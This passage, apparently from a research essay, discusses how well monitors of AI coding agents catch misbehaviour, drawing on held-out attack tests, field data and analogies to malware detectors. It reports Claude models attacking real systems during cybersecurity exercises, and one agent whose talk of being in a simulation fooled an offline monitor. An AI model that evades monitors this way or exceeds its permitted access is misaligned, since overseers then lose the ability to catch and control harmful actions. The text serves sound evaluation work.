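A test of a later version of the same monitor comes closest to comparing held-out and field results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested the monitor on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened monitor caught about half of the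 attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

This is good evidence that the improvement carried over to unseen attacks. Across shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

The field results in the same article measure something different from the 7%, so they can't be compared with it or used to calculate a miss rate. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of those run in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

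OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents offers another partial check. The monitor produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months and, according to IT Brief Australia, flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. If there were twenty such reports, flagging all of them would show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 86%, but only for the kind of misbehaviour that employees notice and report.

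Real incidents are a harder test. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed several cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. A configuration error had given the exercises internet access they were not supposed to have. The company replayed three incidents through auto mode and an offline monitor that reads finished transcripts, including the agent's written reasoning.

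| Agent | Offline monitor | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, probably only because the agent wrote about the harm | Would have blocked 7% of actions |

So which monitor did better depended on the incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was a simulation, which led the offline monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but they came from agents at work rather than from an attack generator.

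Anthropic also reports that newer monitors, built to block sandbox escapes, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It described those monitors a month after disclosing the incidents, so their designers may have had the incidents in mind. If so, the result is weaker evidence that the monitors will catch the next incident.

Recall on real traffic is hard to measure because somebody has to find the attacks that raised no alert. If one session in 1,000 contains an attack and the monitor misses 18% of attacks, a reviewer who reads random sessions without alerts will find about one missed attack in every 5,600 sessions, and would have to read around 280,000 to find 50. Measuring the false-positive rate takes much less reading, because the reviewer can concentrate on the alerts.

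### Malware detectors tested in order of time

Malware researchers have years of real, dated attacks, so they can test whether a detector trained on older attacks works on later ones. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018.

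Both teams first used ordinary cross-validation, which mixes apps from different years, so the training data probably included at least one example of every malware family, as in a pooled split. They then trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them only on later ones. The table below shows the F1 scores.

| Study | Detector | Years mixed | Trained on 2014, tested on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
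| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Pendlebury and colleagues summarise a detector's decline with a measure they call area under time:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}$$

where $f_k$ is the score in month $k$ and $N$ is the number of months. An agent monitor with a recall of 0.92, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.66 in four successive months would have an AUT of about 0.76.

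The detectors' ranking changed as the tests became more realistic. MaMaDroid scored best in the original papers. When the data mixed years but had a realistic share of malware, Drebin scored about the same as a neural network that used the same features. In the time-ordered test, the neural network did better over two years (an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58), although Drebin did better in the first few months.

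That neural network is DeepDrebin, which performs worse than Drebin in the longer study by Kan and colleagues. The two results don't contradict each other, because the later study covers four test years instead of two and uses fewer features. But a developer who had chosen a detector based on the first time-ordered test would have picked the one that did worse in the second.

A test set made up mostly of attacks can hide the whole decline. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of the training and test apps malware, Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.94 and 0.96 in the time-ordered test, about the same as the 0.95 that a rule labelling every app malware would have scored.

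The comparison with agent monitors has limits. New malware families are only one cause of the decline, because old families and harmless apps also change. In addition, a time-ordered test directly estimates the mixture $R$, which includes new families at their real share, while a leave-one-family-out test estimates $R_{\text{new}}$.

Researchers could use malware data to check whether the second estimate helps predict the first. They would hold out each malware family from 2014 in turn, combine the results with the share of new families in 2015 to forecast the detector's recall that year, and compare the forecast with its actual recall. Agent developers could eventually do the same if they recorded the date of every attack and every benign run.

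### Test attacks as stand-ins

Those tests used real malware, whereas evaluators create most of the attacks used to test agent monitors. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, argue that such attacks are only stand-ins for the misbehaviour a monitor will face, so evaluators cannot assume that the miss rate they measure will hold in deployment.

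A monitor's held-out score may not predict how well it works in deployment, for three reasons. The agent in a test may act in ways that it never would under its normal instructions. The test environment is safe and may not resemble the real one. Evaluators also choose a harmful goal in advance, and real misbehaviour may not match any goal they chose.

With the same monitor and tasks, Griffin and colleagues measured miss rates from under 1% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test attacks.

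They conclude that evaluators need a "legitimacy argument", an explicit reason why results on the stand-ins support a claim about deployment. Evaluators often argue that the test was harder than deployment will be. But making a test harder also makes it easier to dismiss a high miss rate as unrealistic, and if evaluators make the test milder, they can't easily show that it was harder than deployment.

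Test attacks may also contain traces of how evaluators made them, which can make the attacks easier or harder to detect. Real misbehaviour has its own peculiarities, such as the talk of a simulation that defeated the offline monitor in the Mythos 5 incident. Griffin and colleagues know of no published test attack that reproduced that talk.

Testing on recorded real misbehaviour would only partly solve the problem, because the records come from earlier agents and the most dangerous behaviour may not have happened yet.

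Using the mean held-out recall as $R_{\text{new}}$ assumes that real attackers resemble the people who wrote the test attacks, because holding out a family doesn't make its attacks more realistic.

The argument is weaker for planted instructions than for an agent's own misbehaviour. A tester can send an agent the same kind of email that an attacker would, and the agent responds as it normally does, without being told to misbehave. The choice of emails and environment can still be unrepresentative.

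### Rejecting weak monitors

A developer can still reject a monitor based on a held-out test if the monitor fails on attacks that somebody could realistically use. A monitor that misses 42% of such attacks has a serious weakness, whatever other attacks turn up later. To approve a monitor because it scored well, however, the developer has to assume that real attacks will be no harder than the test attacks.

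Suppose that half of all candidate monitors would work well in deployment, and that 90% of those and 50% of the rest pass a held-out test. A monitor that passes then has a 64% chance of working well in deployment, up from 50% before the test, while one that fails has a 17% chance.

A failure can also be misleading, because the attacks may contain artefacts that no real attack would have, or the family may be so hard that every monitor fails on it. Developers should therefore agree before the test which families are realistic and what recall they require at what false-positive rate. Otherwise they can too easily explain away a bad result.

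Companies deciding whether to deploy a monitor also need to consider what they would use instead. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission requests in a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but a company that rejected auto mode for missing 11% could end up relying on human review that misses far more.

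Developers can often use a general model with a good prompt instead of a trained monitor. AlignmentCheck, which takes this approach, did much better on AgentDojo than the five detectors trained on AgentDrift. A developer with agents like those in AgentDojo would therefore have had good reason to reject all five detectors, even without knowing how often AlignmentCheck would miss real attacks.
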